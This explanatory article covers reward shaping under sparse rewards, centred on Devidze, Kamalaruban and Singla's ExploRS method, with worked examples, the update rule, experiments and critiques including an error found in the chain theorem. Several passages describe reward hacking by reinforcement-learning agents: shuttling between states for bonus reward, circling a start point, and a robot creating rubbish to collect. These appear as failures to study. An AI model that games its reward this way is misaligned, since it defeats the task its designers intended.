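# Adish Singla's work on exploration-guided reward shaping under sparse rewards

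## Reward shaping, and when it leaves the best behaviour unchanged

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Reward shaping means changing the reward to help the agent learn faster. An agent trained on the altered reward may, however, learn to do something other than the task.

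Adish Singla leads the Machine Teaching Group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany. With Rati Devidze, Parameswaran Kamalaruban and others, he has published three papers on designing rewards that speed up learning. *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), by Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, describes ExpRD, a method in which a teacher who already knows how to do the task writes a few well-placed rewards for a learner. *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards* (2022), by Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, introduces ExploRS, which has no teacher. Instead, the agent adds two things to the task's reward, a part it learns itself and a bonus for exploring. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by the same three researchers, presents ExpAdaRD, in which a teacher rewrites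 the reward as the learner improves. Devidze's doctoral thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), which went online in March 2025, collects all this work.

### A corridor with one reward

A corridor of three states, s1, s2 and s3, illustrates the difficulty. A state is the situation in which the agent has to act, here its position in the corridor. The agent starts at s1 and has two actions, "left" and "right", which move it by one state, except that "left" at s1 leaves it where it is. Taking "right" at s3 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one run of the task. Every other move gives 0. This is the extrinsic reward, which defines the task and is the only measure of the agent's final performance, even if the agent receives other rewards during training. It is also a sparse reward, since it is zero almost everywhere.

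A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The discounted return, used to compare policies, is the sum of the rewards along a run, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step the agent waited for it. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always goes right from s1 gets its reward of 1 on the third move, after waiting two steps, so its return is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The value of a state under a policy is the policy's average return starting from that state. For "always right", the values are 0.81 at s1, 0.9 at s2 and 1 at s3. No other policy does better from any state, so "always right" is the optimal policy and these are the optimal values.

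All the group's papers also use the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in the same state, supposing that the agent returns to the policy afterwards. Going left at s2 puts the agent at s1, where "always right" is worth 0.81, or 0.729 after one step of discounting. Going right would have been worth 0.9, so the advantage of "left" at s2 is −0.171. It is −0.081 at s1 and −0.19 at s3. Under an optimal policy no action has a positive advantage, because a positive one would mean that the policy could be improved.

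The agent starts out knowing none of these numbers. As Devidze explains, an agent that receives no reward signal cannot update its parameters, so it keeps acting at random until it happens to reach a reward. In the corridor, this takes only 12 steps on average if the agent tosses a coin at every step. But in a task where each wrong choice sends the agent back to the start, it will make twenty right choices in a row only about once in a million attempts. Devidze and colleagues note in the ExpRD paper that, in the worst case, learning slows down exponentially with the length of the delay before the reward. Even after the agent first reaches the reward, it has no direct way to tell which of the many actions before it earned the reward.

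### How a careless bonus fails

Rewarding the agent for intermediate steps is an obvious remedy, but it can change which behaviour is best. Suppose a designer adds 0.2 each time the agent enters s2, because s2 is on the way to the goal. From s1, going to the goal is now worth 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01. But the agent can also move back and forth between s1 and s2 forever, collecting 0.2 on every other move, which is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.81), or about 1.05. This is more than it gets by going to the goal, although the extrinsic return is 0. Even at s3, one move from the goal, turning back is worth about 1.05, while reaching the goal is worth 1.

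A smaller bonus would help here, whereas a better learning algorithm would only find the shuttle sooner. The two plans tie at a bonus of 0.19, and at 0.1 going to the goal is clearly better, with a return of 0.91 against 0.53 for shuttling. This threshold is easy to work out in a corridor of three states, but the designer usually can't work it out in a large environment.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, met the same fault in a harder problem, where the agent had to balance a bicycle and drive it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. They commented that the reward function "actually rewarded" such behaviour, as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture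 slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent gained reward on the part of the circle that headed towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

Klassen reduces the case to a small problem in which each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back then give 2 − 1 = 1 in total. Because rewards are not discounted, the agent can repeat this pair until its total exceeds 100. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the pair gives 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without shaping, so the agent no longer gains by repeating it.

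### Shaping by potentials

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned that charge for going back into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a score, its potential Φ(s), and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the discounted change in the score:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the corridor, let s2 have a potential of 0.2 and the other states have 0. Entering s2 now gives an extra reward of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Leaving it gives −0.2 one step later, which is discounted to −0.18 when measured from s1, so shuttling back and forth adds no reward overall. Course slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition that, without discounting, the extra rewards around any cycle should sum to zero.

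The argument for the general case is short. Call the states along a run x0, x1, x2 and so on. The added rewards, with their discounts, are

[γΦ(x1) − Φ(x0)] + γ[γΦ(x2) − Φ(x1)] + γ²[γΦ(x3) − Φ(x2)] + …

The term γΦ(x1) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. After n steps only γⁿΦ(xn) − Φ(x0) remains. If the episode ends, the first of these terms is 0 because the designer gives the final state a potential of 0. If the run goes on forever, the term shrinks towards 0 as γⁿ does, as long as the potentials are bounded. In both cases shaping changes the return by −Φ(x0), which depends only on where the agent started. The return of every policy from a given state therefore changes by the same amount, so shaping leaves the best policies unchanged.

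Klassen points out that this holds for every policy, not only the optimal ones, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the task. The value of taking an action in a state also falls by that state's potential, so all advantages stay the same.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any change to the reward other than potential differences and the rescaling familiar from utility theory may produce suboptimal policies, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced several well-known "bugs" of reward shaping to bonuses that did not come from a potential. The bonus of 0.1 does no harm in this corridor, but we can say so only because we know the corridor. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later extended the result by characterising the full set of transformations that preserve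 optimal policies.

So any potential is safe. Some are much more useful than others, and the best choice is the optimal values themselves. In the corridor these are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the agent then trains on the following rewards:

| State | Potential | Reward for "right" | Reward for "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081 |
| s2 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 |
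| s3 | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 |

The reward for "right" is now 0 in every state, and the reward for "left" is always negative. The agent no longer has to look ahead, because the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. Devidze and colleagues write in the ExpRD paper that rewards like these make the agent's learning "trivial". The new rewards exactly equal the advantages given earlier, because an action's advantage under the optimal policy is the task's reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the present one.

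Writing that table requires the optimal values, and someone who has them has already solved most of the task. In the ExploRS paper, Devidze and colleagues give this as their reason for looking beyond potential-based shaping, which speeds up training only if someone with expert knowledge supplies good potentials.

Rough potentials are easier to construct. Ng and colleagues gave methods for building them from distances and from subgoals. In one test problem, a grid where each step has a reward of -1 and an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8, they estimated the number of steps left by dividing the distance to the goal along the grid by 0.8. They used the negative of this estimate as the potential, and also tried half of it. The optimal policy stays optimal even if the estimate is poor.

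Potential-based shaping can still send the agent the wrong way for a long time. If the corridor's potentials are reversed, so that s1 has 1, s2 has 0.9 and s3 has 0.81, the shaping reward at s1 is −0.19 for "right" and −0.1 for "left". At s2, it is −0.171 for "right" and 0 for "left". "Always right" is still the optimal policy, as the theorem guarantees, but an agent that judges by its first few rewards will head for the wall. The theorem does not bound how long the agent takes to find the optimal policy.

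### Strong and weak invariance

Invariance means that every policy optimal under the designed reward, which the agent trains on, is also optimal under the task's extrinsic reward. In the ExpRD paper, Devidze and colleagues distinguish two forms. Strong invariance requires the two rewards to have exactly the same optimal policies, and potential-based shaping achieves this. The weaker form allows some policies that are optimal for the task to be suboptimal under the designed reward.

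The difference matters when a task has several equally good solutions. Suppose two routes of the same length lead to a goal and the designed reward slightly penalises one of them. Only the other route is then optimal in training. Strong invariance fails but the weaker form holds, which is enough for someone who just wants the task done, because an agent that learns the remaining route loses nothing on the task. The weaker form also gives the designer more freedom. ExpRD uses it to assign no reward in most states, whereas shaping with the optimal values assigns a reward to nearly every state and action.

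The direction of the requirement matters because it is not enough for some good policy to stay optimal. A reward of 0 everywhere would meet that condition, since it makes every policy optimal, including the shuttle.

The ExpAdaRD paper turns the weaker form into a condition that a teacher can check. The teacher has a target policy, which is the good or optimal policy the learner should reach. Devidze and colleagues require that no action's advantage over the target policy be larger under the designed reward than under the extrinsic reward. If the target policy is optimal, a bad action has a negative advantage under the extrinsic reward, and the condition keeps it at least that negative under the designed one. In the corridor, the advantage of "left" at s2 must stay at −0.171 or below. Potential-based shaping leaves it at −0.171. The careless bonus of 0.2 raises it to +0.009, because s1 becomes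 worth 1.01 under "always right", which makes going back there worth 0.909, compared with 0.9 for going on.

This condition is stricter than invariance needs. The harmless bonus of 0.1 also fails it, because the bonus raises "left" at s2 to −0.081, even though "right" is still the best action everywhere. But the condition gives the teacher some protection when agents stop training early. How far a policy falls short of the target depends on the advantages of the actions it takes, so if those are never higher in training than on the task, the shortfall on the task is never larger than the shortfall in training.

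In the thesis, Devidze links the loss of invariance to reward hacking, where an agent exploits the way a reward is built and behaves as nobody intended. The example, from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, is a robot that earns a reward for collecting rubbish and may make more rubbish so that it can collect it later. The corridor shuttle and the circling bicycle fit Devidze's account well, because in both the task was sound and the added reward caused the bad behaviour. The robot fits it less well. If the reward for each piece collected is the extrinsic reward itself, littering is optimal for the task as written, and a shaping method with perfect invariance will only teach the robot to litter sooner. Checking for invariance means comparing the designed reward with the extrinsic one, so it can reveal a mistake in what the designer added but not a mistake in the extrinsic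 reward.

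## How ExploRS builds its own reward

ExploRS is meant for tasks where nobody can supply good potentials, so the agent has to work out extra rewards from its own experience. Two earlier methods, LIRPG and SORS, did this too, and ExploRS adapts its update rule from LIRPG and its training loop from SORS.

### LIRPG and SORS

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, start from the idea that every real agent has limited data, memory and computing power, and so may do better at a task if it trains on something other than the task's own (extrinsic) reward. Their method, LIRPG, works with policy-gradient agents, which improve by working out which small change to their policy's parameters would raise their return. LIRPG adds a second set of parameters, which determine an extra reward for each action in each state, and alternates between two updates.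 The first adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the extrinsic and extra rewards together. The second adjusts the extra reward's parameters to raise the extrinsic return alone, through their effect on the policy.

To calculate this effect, Zheng and colleagues multiply how the extra reward changes the policy by how the policy changes the extrinsic return. They estimate the second factor from the agent's own runs, and the estimate is proportional to those runs' extrinsic return. If every run so far has returned 0, the product is 0 and the extra reward does not change. Meanwhile, the agent trains on an extra reward whose parameters are still at their random starting values.

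SORS learns from comparisons between runs. Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*, store the agent's runs, rank them by extrinsic return and fit a new reward function to the ranking. If two runs have returns G1 and G2 under the new function, the probability that the first run is the better one is taken to be

exp(G1) / (exp(G1) + exp(G2))

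and training adjusts the function to make the observed ranking more probable. With returns of 2 and 1, for example, the probability is 0.73. The new function can pay something at every step, and the agent trains on it in place of the extrinsic reward.

Memarian and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, two reward functions that rank all possible runs in the same order have the same optimal policies. SORS only approximates this because it compares a sample of runs. Using the fitted reward as a potential would have guaranteed that the optimal policies stayed the same. But this amounts to starting the agent with different value estimates, and they decided against it because the agent can "learn away" the effect.

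Runs can be ranked only if their returns differ. When every run returns 0, they tie, and training on ties can only push the fitted returns towards each other, which gives the agent no information about where the goal is.

Neither paper tested its method in that situation. Zheng and colleagues chose 15 Atari games on which the ordinary agent was already known to do well. Memarian and colleagues used six simulated robots that received their accumulated reward every 20 steps, so the rewards were delayed but still arrived regularly. ExploRS is designed for tasks where an agent might receive zero reward for thousands of episodes.

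### The three parts of the reward

In the ExploRS paper, Devidze and colleagues define the designed reward as a sum:

R̂(s, a) = R(s, a) + Rφ(s, a) + B(s)

Here R is the extrinsic reward, Rφ is the learned intrinsic reward with parameters φ, and B is the exploration bonus. During training, the agent receives the bonus for the state it enters.

The bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state:

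B(s) = λ / √N(s), where N(s) = (λ / Bmax)² + number of visits to s

The constant λ sets the general size of the bonus. The first term of N(s) prevents division by zero and makes the bonus for an unvisited state exactly Bmax. With λ and Bmax both set to 1, as in Devidze and colleagues' experiments on a chain of states, the bonus is 1 for an unvisited state, 0.5 after 3 visits, 0.1 after 99 and 0.01 after 9,999. The bonus never reaches 0, and cutting it to a tenth takes roughly a hundred times as many visits.

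Counting visits works only if the agent can return to a state. An agent whose position on a line is any number between 0 and 1 will almost never return to exactly the same position, so the method lets the designer group similar states and count visits to each group. In one task of this kind, the groups were ten segments of the line.

A bonus alone leads the agent to new places but makes little use of what the agent finds there. Devidze and colleagues point out that in tasks with large irrelevant areas, an agent driven by bonuses keeps exploring those areas even after it has found the reward. ExploRS uses the bonus to help the agent reach its first success and the learned reward to exploit that success.

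### Choosing a reward by its effect on the agent

The learned part comes from solving a two-level optimization problem. At the lower level, the agent updates its policy using the designed reward. At the upper level, the method chooses φ to maximize the updated policy's extrinsic return, which measures how well the agent does at the real task.

When the policy is a neural network, it is hard to work out how a change in φ would alter the agent's next policy. Devidze and colleagues therefore do this one calculation as if the agent were a simpler learner. The agent itself keeps its own learning algorithm.

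The imaginary learner takes a single gradient step of size α. As in LIRPG, this gives the product of φ's effect on the policy and the policy's effect on the extrinsic return. Devidze and colleagues evaluate both factors at the current policy, assuming that one small step hardly changes them.

They also assume that the learner keeps a table with a score for each action in each state, and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. This is the formula that SORS applies to pairs of runs, extended to any number of actions. Both factors then become simple. If μ(s, a) is how often the agent is in state s and takes action a, then raising the score of that action changes the extrinsic return at a rate of μ(s, a) times the action's advantage under the extrinsic reward. The learner's step changes the score by α times μ(s, a) times the advantage under the designed reward. The product of the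 two factors shows that φ should give a higher designed advantage to actions that have a positive extrinsic advantage and a lower one to the rest, with most weight on the actions that the agent takes often.

Finally, the imaginary learner looks only one step ahead, so an action's advantage under the designed reward is its immediate reward minus the policy's average immediate reward in that state. The extrinsic reward and the bonus don't depend on φ, so they drop out of the update to φ. The bonus therefore influences the learned reward only by changing where the agent goes.

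The learner is deliberately limited to looking one step ahead. It can't find a distant goal by planning, so a reward that helps it has to carry information about the goal at every step, as the corridor rewards built from the optimal values did.

### The update rule

After these simplifications, the program can update φ from recorded runs. For every step in them, it adds the following to φ:

η · π(a|s) · [G − V(s)] · ∇φ[Rφ(s, a) − Σb π(b|s) Rφ(s, b)]

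Here η is the learning rate and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. G is the extrinsic return the agent collected from this step to the end of the run. V(s) is a separate critic's estimate of the extrinsic return the policy usually gets from s, so G − V(s) roughly measures the action's advantage. ∇φ is the rate at which the last bracket changes as each parameter in φ changes. The exact formula also includes how often the agent visits s, but Devidze and colleagues leave this out.

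Suppose an agent goes left or right with equal probability. On one run it goes right, and its return from there is 0.8 above the critic's estimate. The learned reward is a table with one entry per action in each state, and the learning rate is 0.01. Raising the entry for "right" by 1 raises the last bracket by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and raising the entry for "left" by 1 lowers it by 0.5. The entry for "right" changes by 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.002, and the entry for "left" by −0.002. If the return had been 0.8 below the estimate, the signs would be reversed.

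The same step with a policy that goes right 99% of the time would change each entry by only about 0.00008, so the learned reward barely changes where the policy strongly favours one action. After a single lucky run, the update also favours the wrong turns as well as the correct ones, because the run's return is above the estimate at nearly every step. It takes several runs to tell them apart.

If the agent has seen no reward and the critic's estimates are 0, then G − V(s) = 0 and the learned part of ExploRS's reward does not update. As with LIRPG and SORS, this learning can't start until the agent first succeeds, and only the exploration bonus helps the agent succeed sooner.

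The rule needs only runs and action probabilities, not the derivative of the policy. It therefore also suits Q-learning, in which the agent estimates the value of each action and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. LIRPG requires policy parameters of a kind that a Q-learning agent doesn't have.

### The training loop

Devidze and colleagues adapted the loop from SORS. Each round consists of one episode:

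1. If a policy update is due, the agent updates its policy on the current designed reward, using its latest runs.
2. The agent acts for one episode and stores the run. When the store is full, the oldest run drops out.
3. If a reward update is due, the program applies the rule above to the stored runs. It also fits the critic to their extrinsic returns.
4. The program adds the states visited to the counts, which lowers their bonuses. (In the actual code this happens at every step of the episode.)

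The policy carries over from round to round, so the agent learns the task and its own reward in a single lifetime.

ExploRS updates the policy more often than the learned reward. In the tabular experiments, Devidze and colleagues updated the policy after every 2 episodes with a learning rate of 0.1, and the reward after every 5 with a learning rate of 0.01. They stored 10 runs and used the latest 5 for the policy. With neural networks, they updated the reward only after every 20 episodes. They give stability as the reason. The agent trains on the reward, and the method adjusts the reward according to the agent's results. If the reward changed too fast, the runs used to adjust it would be poor evidence of how the agent responds to the latest version.

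An untrained network also produces arbitrary rewards, the weakness noted above in LIRPG. For the first 5,000 episodes, Devidze therefore trained the reward network but left its output out of the agent's reward. The output always stayed between -0.1 and 0.1. For Q-learning agents, the limit on the table entries was 0.01, a hundredth of the reward at the goal.

### The chain theorem

To show why the two added parts belong together, the ExploRS paper analyses a chain of states. The agent starts at x0 with n1 states to its right and n2 to its left. Taking "right" in the last state on the right pays 1 and ends the episode. Taking "left" in the last state on the left ends it with nothing, and all other moves pay 0. The theorem compares how many steps a simplified learner needs to find an optimal policy with and without each part:

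| Added to the extrinsic reward | Steps according to the theorem | With n1 = 20 and n2 = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | at least 2^(n1 − 1) on average | at least 524,288 |
| Learned reward | at least 2^(n1 − 1) on average | at least 524,288 |
| Bonus | n1 × (n1 + n2 + 2) | 1,240 |
| Both | at most n1 + n2 + 2 | at most 62 |

Without added rewards, the agent moves at random until it happens to reach the goal. From the first success, it learns the value of only the last state. With each further success, it learns the value of the state one step earlier, so it needs 20 successes to learn which way to go from x0.

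The learned reward alone doesn't shorten the agent's search for its first success. After that success, the learned reward immediately gives the agent reward along the whole route, so the agent doesn't need a second success.

With the bonus alone, the agent no longer wanders. A state it has just left has a lower bonus than a new one, so it walks straight to one end of the chain, and in the next episode straight to the other. A trip to the right takes 21 steps and a trip to the left takes 41, so the pair takes 62. The agent still learns the value of only one more state per pair, so it needs 20 pairs, or 1,240 steps.

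With both, the agent reaches the goal on its first or second trip, after at most 62 steps, and the learned reward immediately marks the route.

The two figures of 524,288 are wrong. The proof calculates the chance that a random episode succeeds as (1/2)^20 + (1/2)^22 + (1/2)^24 and so on, which counts only one route of each length. There are 20 routes with one wrong step, because the agent can take that step at any of 20 points, and the number grows quickly for longer routes. A fair random walk from x0 has a 41/61 chance, or about 67%, of reaching the state 20 places to the right before it falls off the left end. It does one or the other after 820 steps on average. Counting the failed episodes, the first success comes after 1,221 steps on average.

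That is also the total for the learned reward alone, so the learned reward is about as fast as the bonus alone. With neither added, the same calculation gives 11,690 steps for all 20 successes. The combination is still by far the fastest, but it is about 20 times faster than either part alone, whereas the theorem suggests it should be more than 8,000 times faster than the learned reward. Devidze's thesis repeats the theorem and proof unchanged.

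The exponential bound for random search would hold if every wrong step sent the agent back to x0. A time limit also makes random search much less likely to succeed. The theorem sets no limit, but the group's experiments on a similar chain stop each episode after 40 steps, and a random walk gets 20 places to the right in that time only about once in 690 attempts.

### What the proof assumes

The chain is deterministic, and the simplified learner is given each action's next state and reward before choosing. It always takes the action that looks best, choosing at random only when there is a tie. In practice, agents have to learn both the next states and the rewards by acting.

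The bonus in the proof also differs from the one in the practical algorithm. The proof's bonus shrinks by a constant factor λ at each visit, and the learner uses it only to choose actions, not to estimate values. In the practical algorithm, the agent trains on a reward that includes the bonus, so the bonus also affects its value estimates. For exploration to die out in time, the proof requires λ ≤ γ with the bonus alone and λ² ≤ γ^n1 with both parts. For γ = 0.99 and 20 steps to the goal, the second condition limits λ to at most about 0.90.

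The simplified learner and the practical algorithm differ most in the learned reward. After a success, the simplified learner gives each state on the route a potential equal to the discounted return from there, and its learned reward is the potential-based shaping reward for these potentials. If the agent went straight to the goal, the potentials along its route are the optimal values. One success is enough because it sets the potentials for the whole route at once. The practical algorithm has no potentials and changes its rewards by a few thousandths at a time, in a direction estimated from the latest runs. The theorem gives no bound on how many successes it needs.

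## How ExploRS performed, and whether it keeps the intended behaviour

Devidze and colleagues tested the practical algorithm on three navigation tasks, Chain, Room and LineK. Each task has two versions. In one, only the goal gives a reward. The other adds a distractor state, whose reward of 0.01 (compared with 1 at the goal) can draw the agent away.

### The tasks and the rival methods

Chain has the same layout as in the theorem, with 20 states to the right of the start and 40 to the left, but reaching the goal no longer ends the episode. The agent can stay there and collect a reward of 1 at every step until the episode ends at step 40. With a discount factor of 0.99, going straight to the goal yields a return of about 14.9. The distractor is 15 states to the left of the start, and stepping back and forth there yields only about 0.1. But the distractor is easier to find. An agent moving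 at random collects a reward there in about one episode in 87, compared with about one in 1,470 at the goal.

Room is a small grid of four rooms, with the goal in the top-right corner and the distractor in the bottom-left room. The agent has a limit of 30 steps. In both Chain and Room, 5% of the agent's moves go wrong at random.

In LineK the agent's position is any number between 0 and 1. It starts between 0.3 and 0.4, and has to fetch a key at the left end before going to the goal area at the right end. Only one of the ten keys works. The action "pickCorrect" takes that key, "pickWrong" takes one of the other nine at random, and the agent can't swap keys afterwards. With the correct key, each "right" action in the goal area gives a reward of 1 until the episode ends after 60 steps. In the distractor version, an agent without the correct key also gets a reward of 0.01 in the goal area. Going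 straight there earns about 0.4 over an episode, compared with nearly 30 for fetching the correct key first.

Devidze and colleagues compared six reward schemes:

| Scheme | What it adds to the extrinsic reward |
|---|---|
| No shaping | Nothing |
| SORS variant | A reward fitted to the ranking of the agent's runs |
| LIRPG variant | A learned reward, calculated for an imaginary learner that looks ahead to the end of the run |
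| Learned reward only | The learned part of ExploRS |
| Bonus only | The exploration bonus of ExploRS |
| ExploRS | Both parts |

They trained a tabular agent on Chain and Room with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and also used Q-learning on Chain. They used REINFORCE with a small neural network on LineK. They averaged results over 20 runs for Chain and Room and 30 for LineK. ExploRS did best in all eight comparisons, always beating each of its two parts used alone.

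### How a learned reward can reinforce a poor success

In LineK with distractors, the three schemes that learn a reward but have no bonus did worse than no shaping. In Chain with a distractor, the same three could also fail or settle on poor policies.

The update rule may explain this. Suppose an agent in LineK has never received a reward and happens to walk to the goal area without a key. Its return of about 0.4 is well above the critic's estimate of 0, so the program raises the learned reward for "right" and lowers it for the other actions. The agent then goes right more often, although the keys are on the left. The learned reward can reach 0.1 per step, ten times the distractor's reward. Once the agent strongly favours "right", the updates to the learned reward become small, so the mistake is slow to undo. An agent without shaping is also drawn to the distractor, but it has no learned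 reward to strengthen that preference.

SORS has another weakness here, because it uses only the order of the runs and ignores how much their rewards differ. A run that earns 0.01 and a run that earns 30 both rank above a run that earns nothing.

ExploRS uses the same learned reward, but its bonus for an unvisited state is 1, a hundred times the distractor's reward. In LineK, it counts visits to 110 groups of states, one for each combination of the line's ten segments and the eleven possibilities for the key the agent holds, including none. An agent that picks up a new key and carries it along the line therefore earns a large bonus in every segment. When it reaches the goal area with the correct key, the return is so much larger that the learned reward starts to favour fetching that key.

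The agent's extra bonus for carrying a key depends on how the designer groups the states. If the groups had ignored the keys, the agent would not have earned it. So in a task like LineK, ExploRS still benefits from someone knowing which features matter.

### How strong the evidence is

The paper reports learning curves with standard errors but no table of final scores, so the size of ExploRS's advantage is hard to state exactly. The scale on the LineK plots is marked only up to 15, about half of what the best policy would earn, so even ExploRS seems to have fallen well short of that policy on average after 50,000 episodes.

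Devidze and colleagues also compared ExploRS with their own variants of the rival methods. Their version of SORS keeps the extrinsic reward, which the original replaces. Their version of LIRPG replaces the original's gradient calculation with a modified form of the ExploRS update. In LineK, this LIRPG variant looks ahead only from the first state of each run, to save computation and reduce variance. ExploRS beat these variants in the experiments, but that is weaker evidence of how it compares with the published methods.

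The limits on the learned rewards and the 5,000-episode delay in LineK also matter. During the delay, ExploRS gave its agent the same kind of reward as the bonus-only scheme, so any early lead over the other learned-reward schemes came from the bonus. Devidze and colleagues found that changing the settings had little effect on the tabular results, and they used the same settings for Chain and Room.

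Singla and his coauthors acknowledge three limitations. They tested ExploRS in simple environments, they would like a more principled way to combine the bonus with the learned reward, and they have no rigorous analysis of how fast or how stably an agent learns with it.

### The "noisy TV" problem

A well-known weakness of exploration bonuses is that they can reward an agent for watching random noise. If a maze contains a television that shows a new random picture at every moment, an agent that earns a bonus for whatever it fails to predict may watch forever, because it can never predict the next picture. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, recall an experiment by Burda and colleagues in which an agent became "addicted" to a screen of flashing random images. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, explain that such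 a bonus guides the agent poorly because the pictures are surprising but contain no information that would help it earn more reward.

Counting visits can lead to the same result if every picture counts as a new state, because the agent then receives the full bonus each time. ExploRS avoids this if the designer puts all the pictures in one group, so that the bonus fades as the agent watches. Otherwise the agent still receives a bonus of 1 per step for watching the television, as much as it gets for reaching the goal in these tasks. The learned reward would do little to make a neural agent stop watching, since it can't exceed 0.1 per step.

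None of the environments in Devidze and colleagues' experiments has an endless supply of new observations, although they list the "noisy TV" among the problems that the environments let them study. The closest is "pickWrong" in LineK, which produces a random and useless key, but the agent runs out of new keys after nine. The experiments therefore show only that ExploRS copes with a limited amount of irrelevant novelty.

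### Whether ExploRS guarantees invariance

ExploRS should come close to invariance because it adjusts the learned reward to raise the extrinsic return, and because the bonus for a state fades as the agent visits it.

But ExploRS does not enforce invariance. The update is designed only to make small improvements to the agent's current policy, so it can strengthen a poor policy, as in LineK. The practical algorithm also doesn't use potentials, so the agent can receive reward each time it repeats a loop of states.

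The limit on the learned reward reduces the risk that it changes the intended behaviour but doesn't eliminate it. At 0.1 per step, the learned reward can total as much as 6 over a 60-step episode, or about 4.5 after discounting. It can raise one policy's return by this much and lower another's by the same amount, which shifts the difference between them by about 9. In LineK, fetching the correct key is better than walking straight to the goal area by about 29, so the learned reward can't reverse that ranking. It could still make a policy that wastes several steps look best.

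So fetching the key was still the better of these two plans in LineK, even with the learned reward. The learned-reward schemes probably failed there because the learned reward made that plan harder to discover. The same limit would offer much less protection in a task that gives a reward only once. In the three-state corridor, a loop that gives 0.1 at every step would be worth 1, more than the 0.81 for going to the goal.

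A table in Devidze's thesis compares types of reward design and marks self-supervised methods, which learn their rewards without an expert, as lacking invariance. The accompanying text mentions LIRPG and SORS but not ExploRS. ExploRS also learns its reward without an expert, and that reward has the same general form as LIRPG's, so ExploRS probably lacks invariance too, though Devidze does not state this.

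One could also examine the learned reward directly. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) treats rewards that differ only by a potential-based term as equivalent and reduces each such set to one representative, in order to train agents that cope with errors in the reward. Applying the same reduction to ExploRS would show how much of the learned reward can change the ranking of policies.

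In the checklist submitted with the ExploRS paper, Devidze and colleagues marked the question about negative societal impacts "N/A", explaining that because the work is algorithmic and empirical, they did not foresee any direct negative impacts from it in its present form. This is reasonable for agents in a chain or a small grid. If the agent's behaviour had real consequences, the missing guarantee would be a good reason to check the trained policy against the extrinsic reward.

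### Tests by other researchers

Haozhe Ma and colleagues at the National University of Singapore have tested ExploRS in two papers, each time comparing it with a method of their own. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent* (Ma, Sima and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReLara, in which a second agent chooses extra rewards for the first and learns which ones lead the first agent to a higher extrinsic return.

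One study compared ReLara, ExploRS and five other methods on ten tasks with simulated robots and a car, where the agent receives a reward of 1 only when it meets the task's target. ExploRS scored lower than soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm without reward shaping, on eight of the ten. When a two-legged robot had to keep its body above a certain height, ExploRS averaged 2.5 and SAC averaged 71.0. On the same kind of task with a humanoid robot, however, ExploRS scored 158.1, close to ReLara's 160.3, while SAC scored 4.6.

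The underlying learning algorithm may explain part of these gaps. On several tasks, ExploRS scored about the same as PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm that Ma and colleagues ran without shaping. But PPO solved the car task with an average of 0.93, while ExploRS scored −0.99.

Ma, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, tested ExploRS on 14 tasks, including five Atari games. Their own method, SASR, rewards a state according to how often it has appeared in successful runs. It draws the reward at random from a distribution that narrows as evidence accumulates, so the rewards vary widely at first and encourage exploration. The table shows some of the final scores:

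| Task | ExploRS | Count-based bonus | SAC | SASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot crawls a set distance | 12.0 | 75.1 | 25.3 | 139.8 |
| Humanoid stands up | 9.3 | 72.7 | 9.9 | 79.8 |
| Humanoid stays upright | 182.8 | 195.0 | 2.5 | 195.8 |
| Robot arm reaches a target | 0.7 | 4.6 | 156.5 | 170.2 |
| Pitfall (Atari) | 57.6 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 93.0 |
| Montezuma's Revenge (Atari) | 3,971.5 | 1,400.1 | 0.0 | 6,737.9 |

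The count-based method is the most useful comparison, because the ExploRS bonus follows the same approach. ExploRS did better on five of the 14 tasks, four of them in Atari games, worse on eight and equally badly on one. In the 2022 experiments, by contrast, adding the learned reward to the bonus always helped.

Ma and colleagues say the results are weak because methods like ExploRS keep rewarding novelty and "fail to return to the final objectives". They may be right, but an agent that never found the goal would also score low, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

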